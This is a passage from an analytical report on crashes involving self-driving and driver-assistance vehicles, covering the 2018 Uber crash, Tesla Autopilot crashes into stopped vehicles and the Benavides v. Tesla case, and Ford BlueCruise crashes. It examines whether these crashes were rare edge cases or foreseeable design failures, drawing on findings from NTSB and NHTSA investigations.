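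The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have impaired. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticised the NTSB for ranking the operator's inattention above Uber's failures, because her loss of vigilance was predictable. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024) notes.

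The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Ladkin was fairly sympathetic, since engineers who leave two safety systems running have to analyse every way they might interact, but he thought changing the frequencies would have been better. Uber did change them after the crash, and worked with Volvo to settle which system would have priority.

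Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. This is a favourable estimate, because Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

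### A common scene that the design left out

Uber knew that people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they "routinely encountered" jaywalkers while the system was driving, and Uber had them practise in training with dummies that crossed the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If they met someone crossing on only one run in a thousand, that would make 50 encounters. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement and noted that more than 70 percent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections.

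Ladkin found it hard to believe that a system would have no category for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. He thought any decent hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong before they test, would have caught both that omission and the discarding of past movement. He is persuasive about the omission, because anyone could think of a jaywalker without experience of self-driving cars. The danger of discarding past movement is less obvious, since it can do harm only when labels change, and engineers would have noticed it only if they had asked what happens then.

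It is unclear whether this was a known limitation. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block, and whoever designed the prediction software presumably knew which goals it assigned, but the NTSB does not show that anyone had connected the two facts. Doing so was nobody's main job, because Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan at the time.

### What the bicycle explains

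One argument is that the crash involved a rare combination of circumstances. Herzberg was crossing a 16-metre-wide road at night in a dark coat, walking beside a bicycle that, according to Tempe police, was "laden with plastic shopping bags". The bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 150 metres of the road, and a nearby musical event had probably raised that count. The road carried 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. People crossing there after dark with a loaded bicycle must have been much rarer than pedestrians in general. Streetsblog SF (2018) objected that reports of the shopping bags implied Uber was not at fault, but the bags may still have affected what the lidar measured.

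An object that is part pedestrian and part bicycle could well confuse a classifier. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a small trial in which lidar software mistook a cyclist heading straight for the sensor for a pedestrian, because the two are about equally wide. That was the only error among 48 tracked objects, judged by the label each had for most of its track. But the software also gave another object several labels in turn while it was still estimating the object's size. The suggested remedy was to give more weight to the object's history, whereas Uber's software discarded that history when making predictions. Some label changes are therefore normal, though Herzberg's continued for an unusually long time.

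Other evidence suggests that she was not especially hard to recognise. Kohli and Chadha (2018), in *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, ran four off-the-shelf detectors on the dashboard video that Uber had released, which made the road look much darker than it was. Two of them found a person one frame after her whole outline became visible, about 0.9 seconds before impact. That would have been too late to stop, and finding a person in a single frame is easier than tracking one for five seconds. Still, the result suggests that the bicycle did not make her unrecognisable.

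Uber's own test, described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, is more telling. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. The sensors had evidently collected enough information to avoid hitting her. The test is weaker evidence that Uber could have built such software before the crash, because its engineers had had six months to improve it and knew exactly which scene it had failed on.

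By then Uber had also made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed and account for pedestrians who cross mid-block. Uber tested these changes together with others, so the result does not show whether any one of them alone would have been enough.

One strong point for the rare-combination view is that the old software might have classified Herzberg steadily as a pedestrian, measured her movement and braked if she had been walking without a bicycle. Uber's records of earlier incidents also include no collision with a pedestrian across all those runs, so the fault may have needed something unusual to expose it. But that record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software changed over time and earlier encounters may have ended safely only because an operator was watching the road and could take over.

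Even so, the bicycle explains the unstable label better than it explains the failure to brake. The label mattered so much only because the software discarded Herzberg's past movement each time the label changed and expected anything labeled a bicycle to follow its lane. Koopman, who treats any mistake by an automated vehicle as a gap in its training, would count this as an edge case. But more recordings of people pushing bicycles would have improved only the classification. A cyclist riding straight across the road might have had a steady label, but judging from the log, the software would still have expected the bicycle to continue along its lane.

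## Vehicles stopped on the road: Tesla Autopilot, 2018 to 2023

On 13 August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE21-020, into eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. It covered 765,000 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads from the 2014 model year onwards (Krisher, 2021, *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles*). NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022 and renumbered it EA22-002. By then it had added six crashes and dropped one because the other vehicle had been out of traffic with its lights off. Some of the added crashes involved trucks that carry a crash cushion to shield road crews.

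NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes the sixteen crashes. All of them happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road for which Tesla intended Autopilot, so the NTSB's complaint about Williston, that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not intended for, does not apply. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 230 metres away at 65 mph. The collision warning came on in most of the crashes and emergency braking in about half, but too late to prevent the impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

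### The fire truck at Culver City

The earliest of the sixteen happened on the morning of 22 January 2018 in Culver City, California. A fire truck responding to a crash on the other side of Interstate 405 was parked diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights flashing. A Model S on Autopilot was following a large SUV or pickup at 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the impact, the vehicle ahead moved right to avoid the fire truck. The Tesla no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated towards the 80 mph its driver had set. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the Tesla detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning, but did not apply emergency braking. It hit the fire truck at 31 mph, and nobody was hurt.

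Engineers call this a cut-out. It is hard for a driver-assistance system because the vehicle ahead hides the obstacle until late, and the NTSB accepted that the short view makes the threat harder to assess. But the system failed to recognise the truck as an obstacle while the car still had ample room to stop. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the truck was about 35 metres away three seconds before impact, and a car travelling at 21 mph needs only about 7 metres to stop with firm braking.

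Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking still required the radar and camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent that agreement. A fire truck at an angle might be such a shape, which is the best argument for calling the Culver City crash a rare combination of circumstances. Nobody could check whether the truck's shape had this effect, because the camera's data were not available.

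Tests elsewhere make the edge-case explanation less persuasive. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, tested several makers' systems in 2018. The NTSB noted that emergency braking had difficulty with stationary vehicles even without a cut-out, and that several models had done poorly in such tests. Designers had accepted some of this weakness to avoid false braking. The weakness was general among cars of the period and was not limited to unusual cases such as a fire truck parked at an odd angle.

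The driver was having coffee and a bagel. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, and it gave no warning during that time because Tesla's software waited ten minutes to give one at such low speeds. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and over-reliance on the system, his use of it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance, and Autopilot's design, which let him stop paying attention.

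### A warning in the manual

Tesla had told owners about this weakness. Its manual said that the cruise control, which manages speed in Autopilot, "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way and reveals something stationary. Fox 13's *The most dangerous thing about Autopilot is that it's called Autopilot* quoted the warning in July 2016, eighteen months before the Culver City crash. The warning appears again in Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, from a 2018 Model 3 manual. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* still includes a similar warning, which also covers slow-moving vehicles.

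The stationary vehicle was therefore a known limitation. Critics could complain that the manual never mentioned a crossing truck like the one at Williston, but Tesla had described almost everything about the Culver City scene in advance except the low speed. The scene may still have been rare per mile driven, but Tesla could hardly claim that it was unforeseen.

The warning also helped Tesla. Although it undermines the claim that the scene was rare, it lets the company argue that the driver was careless for not being ready. The strength of that argument depends on whether drivers know about the warning and can act on it. The Culver City driver had received a manual but never read it. Even a driver who had read it would have had three or four seconds to respond when the vehicle ahead moved over, which is enough for someone watching the road but very little for someone who has come to trust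 the car.

### What 956 crashes show

NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and published its evidence in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes, reported through August 2023, in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 of them, they examined data recorders, logs and video from the cars' cameras. For the other 510, which were more recent, they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, with video and logs for some.

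They set aside 489 crashes, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, there was too little evidence, or Autopilot had played no part. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people in total. In the other 256, the car left its lane or the road, either because it lost grip on a slippery surface or because the driver had unknowingly switched off the automatic steering.

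For 109 of the frontal crashes, all from the more closely examined group, the investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more in 59 of these crashes, including 19 with at least ten seconds. It would have been visible for between two and five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in 8. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where the investigators could trace what the driver did, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

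An attentive driver could therefore have avoided many of these crashes. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs roughly 115 metres to stop. Only 8 of the 109 times were under two seconds, which is evidence against the version of the edge-case argument that says these crashes mostly involved things that appeared without warning.

The analysis does not explain why the cars failed to respond. NHTSA says that they met circumstances "outside of Autopilot's object or event detection response capabilities", which does little more than restate that they did not respond. The analysis also does not break down the 211 crashes by what the car hit, the angle of the other vehicle or the lighting. The things hit include stopped emergency vehicles, the crossing truck at Warrenton and a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The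 analysis does not rule out the rare-combination view, under which Autopilot could have coped with thousands of ordinary stopped vehicles and failed at a couple of hundred unusual ones.

Where investigators could see a hazard in footage from the Tesla's own cameras, the cameras had captured it, so the software probably failed to recognise it or decide to brake. However, an investigator who already knows what the car is about to hit will find it in a blurred image more easily than software will.

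The count cannot be turned into a crash rate either. Tesla's cars reported crashes to the company mainly when an airbag or a similar device had fired, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. Tesla therefore missed an unknown number of crashes. Most other makers relied on customers to report crashes and probably missed even more, so NHTSA did not base its argument on Tesla's higher count.

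### Misuse that a designer can foresee

NHTSA opened the second stage of the investigation under the subject "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes" and closed it under "Autopilot System Driver Controls". The focus had shifted from cars failing to stop for fire engines to driver inattention.

A carmaker can blame a crash on a rare scene or an inattentive driver without having to change the car. In 2022, NHTSA rejected driver inattention as a complete defence. The designers of a driver-assistance system have to consider how drivers will really behave when using it, and misuse that the design makes foreseeable does not rule out a defect.

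The sixteen crashes supported this reasoning. In all eleven that had detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of these drivers received their first reminder to pay attention in the final minute, if they received one at all. "Misuse" doesn't describe this well, since most of the drivers were doing what the car checked for, which was applying force to the steering wheel. The NTSB had already concluded after the Williston crash that this was a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

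NHTSA had applied the same principle in the Williston case but had accepted Tesla's warnings as sufficient. By 2024 it had evidence from hundreds of crashes suggesting that they were not. Comparisons with other carmakers had helped Tesla in 2017 but now counted against it. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. The other systems it tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

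After the NTSB published its Culver City findings, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot on, that its data showed they were safer than drivers without it, and that the company had adjusted the timing of the system's warnings. A system could prevent many crashes in ordinary traffic and still make a crash into a stopped fire engine more likely if drivers using it look away more. Tesla's published crash rates also counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired.

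### The recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla said in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), that in certain circumstances the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the system simpler to switch on and off, added extra checks outside controlled-access highways, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

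Although NHTSA had found fault with the design, all the measures Tesla listed concerned the driver, and they consisted largely of more supervision. None was meant to make the car better at detecting a stopped vehicle. Starting with the driver is sound, because a driver-assistance system will always miss something, and then only the driver can prevent a crash. But the recall did not fix the original weakness, so drivers still had to compensate for it.

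Tesla worked on detection separately. By October 2021, NHTSA was asking about software updates Tesla had made to help its cars recognise emergency lights in low light. Tesla's engineers could evidently describe at least part of the scene well enough to write software for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such scenes are too varied to prepare for. The existence of the updates does not show that they worked for every arrangement of trucks and lights.

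NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. In NHTSA's own tests with the cabin camera covered, the update did not change how the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Twenty crashes among two million cars are too few to show that the update had no effect, but they show that it did not fully fix the problem. Nearly all the cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

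### The driver as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what critics suspect in such cases. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

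The idea only partly fits the Tesla crashes. A Tesla driver can brake at any moment, and in more than half of the crashes that NHTSA timed, the driver had at least five seconds to do so. The drivers had control but were not paying attention, partly because of Autopilot's design. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) draws on an older finding, the "ironies of automation", that adding automation can make the human supervisor worse at the job.

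Robertson, a law professor, argues that carmakers are probably wrong to say that the driver alone is legally responsible. Existing product liability law allows courts to divide responsibility, and she wants them to treat the driver and the car as one system. She also appeals to the principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. If a court considers a single crash, that seems to be the driver, who only had to look up. But if it considers all two million cars, it may be the company, because changing the software may take much less effort than every driver staying alert for years.

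### A parked car in Key Largo

A jury in Miami had to make that division in 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S home along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited cars to 45 mph there, but he had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

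According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), both sides agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but had not sounded an alarm or braked. They disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had suspended emergency braking. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

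The plaintiffs complained that Tesla's design let drivers use Autopilot on a kind of road for which the manual said the steering function was not intended, as at Williston. They also complained that the car checked the driver's attention only through the steering wheel, and that Tesla had built emergency braking to respond only to objects in the car's lane. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattention. He often got round them by pulling over, putting the car into park and setting off again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict him. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

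They also relied on statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. In September 2016 he said a new radar-based braking system did not need to recognise an object, because "it just knows that there's something dense that it is going to hit". Tesla's manual at the time warned that the car might not brake for stationary vehicles. McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, though, so the contradiction is more relevant to Tesla's conduct than to what McGee believed.

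Tesla (2025) gave its full answer in a post-trial motion to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the outcome, citing tests showing that even the most advanced models of that year could not have avoided a crash at his speed. According to the motion, the Tahoe stood well off the road, where emergency braking systems of the period did not monitor for obstacles. Tesla said that it had met or exceeded industry standards and had given clear, repeated warnings, which McGee neither read nor followed.

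Tesla also argued that the plaintiffs' experts had only speculated that a different design would have changed the driver's behaviour, and that evidence about Musk, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the car's data had prejudiced the jury. It said that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing the maker would discourage such features and lead to more deaths. Finally, it objected to the punitive damages because a Florida appeal court had ruled out such damages earlier in 2025 in the suit over the Delray Beach crash, on what Tesla called a materially identical record.

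Tesla's strongest argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that switching Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. One of them, Missy Cummings, thought the measures in the 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash by suspending him from Autopilot that day. Tesla's claim about the state of the art is weaker. It may well be true that no car in 2019 would brake for a vehicle off the road, but General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Tesla argued that no 2019 car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, which is easier to defend than a claim that no car had any of them.

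Tesla also called McGee's conduct "outlier behavior", which applies the edge-case argument to the driver instead of the scene. His 23 strikeouts suggest that he was worse than most, and few drivers hold down the accelerator while searching the floor. But looking away while the car drives itself was common in the crashes NHTSA examined, and Tesla had a record of McGee doing it. Tesla's warnings to drivers also could not protect the two people standing beside the Tahoe.

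Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admission of careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible. She also let the claim of inadequate warnings proceed, partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in a manual on a touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled and was not a defendant. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026).

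Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July those states' attorneys general asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not face punishment when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

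## Two stationary cars at night: Ford BlueCruise, 2024

Ford's BlueCruise had two safeguards that the NTSB had found missing from Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel only on limited-access highways that Ford had mapped in detail, and a camera on the steering column tracked their eyes. Yet in early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es on hands-free BlueCruise ran into stationary cars at more than 70 mph, in crashes eight days apart that killed three people. The drivers didn't brake or steer away, and the cars didn't brake automatically.

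### San Antonio and Philadelphia

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. Nobody could establish why, although its driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver. The road was dry, lit and straight. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

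The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. BlueCruise warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked up three times, never for longer than 0.4 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The system gave no further warning in those five seconds because it did so only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance of 0.2 seconds at the road restarted the count.

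The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a temporary 45 mph zone. Both men died. One was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a laboratory also found cannabis in her blood. An image from the car's own camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. This kept her eyes pointed towards the windscreen, and the system rated her as attentive with high confidence. Police charged her with vehicular homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands Free Driving Systems Confuse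 Drivers but Carmakers Push for More*.

### What the Philadelphia car recorded

The module that should have stored the San Antonio car's sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The Philadelphia car's module saved the last two seconds of data.

Two seconds before impact, the system was tracking one vehicle, 71 metres ahead and to the right, moving at a little under 50 mph. The NTSB believes this was a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved round the stopped cars. The Elantra was nearer, about 64 metres away, but it does not appear in the log. Its absence is weak evidence that the system had missed it, because the module records only the vehicle that the system treats as the one in front. But from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, after the Genesis had disappeared from the log, the combined camera and radar data contained no vehicle ahead.

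The system registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres away 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 out of 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but it is unclear whether the warning sounded. The camera alone never detected a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar.

The confidence score explains why emergency braking stayed off at the end, but even full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have slowed the car by less than 9 mph. The system needed to register the Elantra much earlier. The score had also been 0 for the Genesis, although the system had located that car well enough to measure its speed, so the score probably rated the threat an object posed rather than whether the object was there.

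The camera captured the Elantra. A stored image from one second before impact shows the back of a car about 30 metres away and what appears to be a person beside it. The image from a second earlier shows only distant lights or reflectors. The stored images are only 120 by 160 pixels, so they are a poor guide to how much detail the software had.

### The 62 mph rule

BlueCruise's cruise control, which manages speed, and automatic emergency braking could each have slowed the cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025, as EA25001. The main finding, in NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), was that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more, because of the risk of false detections at long distances.

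The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph, but both Fords were travelling well above either figure. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. Cruise control could still follow a car to a halt at the end of a queue, but it would not slow for one that had stopped before coming into range.

The rule applies regardless of darkness, bends or hidden cars, so cruise control in a Mach-E doing 72 mph would not have slowed for a stationary car in plain view on a straight road at noon. Ford had not restricted emergency braking in this way, but it told the NTSB that emergency braking needed high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford did not expect any current system of that kind to reach such confidence for a stationary car at night and at highway speed. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard in those conditions, by Ford's account.

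Ford sold the system for these same conditions. Hands-free BlueCruise worked only on limited-access highways, where traffic often moves faster than 62 mph, and it allowed speeds of up to 80 mph. The restriction to highways would have made a difference at Williston, but here it meant that hands-free BlueCruise ran only on the roads where the rule most often applied.

Ford did not mention the rule in the owner's manual. The company wrote that emergency braking could detect vehicles, moving or stationary, up to the car's top speed, and warned that detection could be worse at night, particularly for vehicles without tail lights. A Ford owner who read the manual closely could have ended up more confident than before. Tesla, by contrast, had told its owners that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles. NHTSA reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports from Ford and Lincoln drivers and found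 a pattern of complaints that cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle. Many of those drivers had not expected this, and avoided a collision only because they braked hard or emergency braking activated.

### Why radar confuses a stopped car with a bridge

Radar cannot use speed to tell a stopped car from a bridge or a sign, just as it could not with the crossing trailer at Williston. The software has to judge whether the object is in the lane, above it or beside it mostly from its direction, which radar measures much less accurately than speed.

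Direction is hardest to judge at long range. An overhead sign 5 metres higher than the radar is about 7 degrees above the horizontal at 40 metres, but less than 2 degrees above it at 150 metres. A bridge support 4 metres to the side of the car's path is nearly 6 degrees off centre at 40 metres and only 1.5 degrees at 150. Many car radars cannot reliably distinguish such small angles. Bends make this worse, because a sign beside the road ahead can lie directly in front of the car.

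A camera can resolve the doubt by recognising the shape of a car. But a car seen from behind at 150 metres is only about 0.7 degrees wide, and at night it may appear only as two red lights. Ford told the NTSB that long range brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". This is sound as engineering, but there is disagreement over what Ford should have done about it.

### False braking against missed cars

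The faster a car is going, the farther from an obstacle it has to start braking. At a gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 67 metres from 45 mph, 128 metres from 62 mph and 173 metres from 72 mph. At 45 mph, a car can start braking fairly close to an object, where the angles are larger and the camera has more information. At 72 mph, it has to start braking at a distance where a stopped car and a bridge support may be almost indistinguishable.

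Highways have so many harmless fixed objects that even a small error rate can make false braking more common than braking for a real stopped car. Suppose, with invented figures, that a highway has ten signs, bridges and other fixed objects per mile, and that the system mistakes one in 100,000 of them for a stopped car. It would brake falsely once every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for an ordinary driver. Suppose also that it meets a stopped car in its lane once every 50,000 miles, the rate assumed earlier for a motorway. It would then brake falsely five times for every real stopped car, despite being right about 99.999 percent of the fixed objects. To make the two equally common, it would have to mistake only one object in 500,000.

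The rarity of stopped cars matters here because drivers pass so many signs for each one that even a very accurate detector would brake mostly for signs. But the scene was still foreseeable, since Ford had thought about stopped cars carefully enough to write a rule about them.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An attentive driver will usually brake for a stopped car whatever the system does. Suppose one driver in a thousand fails to. At the rates above, a system that ignored stopped cars would have one high-speed crash every 50 million miles. A system that braked for them would prevent that crash but brake falsely 5,000 times. The question is whether 5,000 sudden slowdowns do more harm than one crash into a standing car at 70 mph.

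NHTSA's investigation of false braking in Teslas, PE22002, offers some evidence about that. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and NHTSA opened it after several hundred drivers reported sudden braking with nothing in the lane ahead. The braking came from cruise control and the systems built on it, including Autopilot, not from emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows across the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, close to the gentle braking assumed above, so the complaints are a reasonable guide to what false braking by Ford's cruise control would have been like.

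NHTSA counted reports on about 25,900 cars and identified no collisions. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. On this evidence, false braking frightens drivers far more often than it injures anyone, which weakens the case for switching off the response altogether.

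The evidence has limits. If false braking caused one in 50,000 of these cars to crash, there would be about a 60 percent chance of finding no crashes among 25,900. Drivers usually cut the braking short by pressing the accelerator, but an inattentive driver might be slow to do so. A lorry close behind would also have less room to react than a car. Ford could add that drivers who tire of false braking turn the system off or stop trusting it, and so lose its benefits in ordinary traffic.

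Removing the radar did not stop the false braking either. The pattern of complaints partly matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA did not report whether the software had become better at telling shadows from obstacles or Tesla had simply made the cars less likely to brake, which would also make them miss more real obstacles.

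Ford also had the option of ignoring a doubtful object at 170 metres and braking hard for it at 45, once the sensors had a better view. The NTSB calculated that emergency braking from 146 feet (about 45 metres) would have reduced a 74 mph impact to about 39 mph. It cited a study of rear-end collisions in which the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76 percent at the higher speed and below 1 percent at the lower one. Late braking would therefore have helped considerably, but it depends on detecting the car by then. In Philadelphia the Ford was 45 metres from the Elantra about 1.4 seconds before impact, and at that point the log had no record of a vehicle ahead.

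If cruise control cannot safely respond to stationary vehicles above 62 mph, Ford could have capped hands-free driving at that speed. The cap would have required no better sensors and caused no false braking. But it would have made the system less attractive on a road with a 70 mph limit, and driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic has its own risks. Ford instead kept the higher speed and relied on the driver. The NTSB has since asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie the top speed of driver-assistance systems to what they can handle.

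### How much the circumstances explain

The Philadelphia crash better supports the view that the car failed because of a rare combination of conditions. The Elantra stood on a bend, just over a slight crest and between two street lamps, with little direct light on it. Even with no traffic in the way, a driver doing 71 mph would have had it in view for only about five seconds. The Genesis may have hidden it for part of that time, but the NTSB could not tell, because the log does not go back far enough to show when the Genesis changed lanes. The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers, so the scene was evidently difficult for a person too.

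The San Antonio crash had few of these complications. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, but she estimated that this was 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that her car had not been hiding the Honda from the Ford. A stopped vehicle was not a freak event on that road either. In five years, the 1,300 feet before the site had seen 68 crashes, more than one a month, and crashes tend to leave vehicles standing in or near the lanes.

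Ford told The Wall Street Journal that the design of its cruise control neither caused nor contributed to either crash. It said the 62 mph rule was meant to prevent false braking and that emergency braking still worked above that speed. It also argued that both people and systems may have too little time to respond in some conditions, such as approaching an unlit car at highway speed at night.

The argument about time fits Philadelphia better than San Antonio, where an attentive driver had up to 12 seconds. The cars also probably had lights on. The Honda's bulbs showed that a brake or parking light was on at impact, and a hazard light was flashing when police arrived, although neither the Ford's driver nor the Chevrolet's remembered seeing any lights. In Philadelphia, a passing driver said he had seen hazard lights on a stopped sedan. The assurance that emergency braking still worked above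 62 mph carries little weight, because Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to activate in conditions like these.

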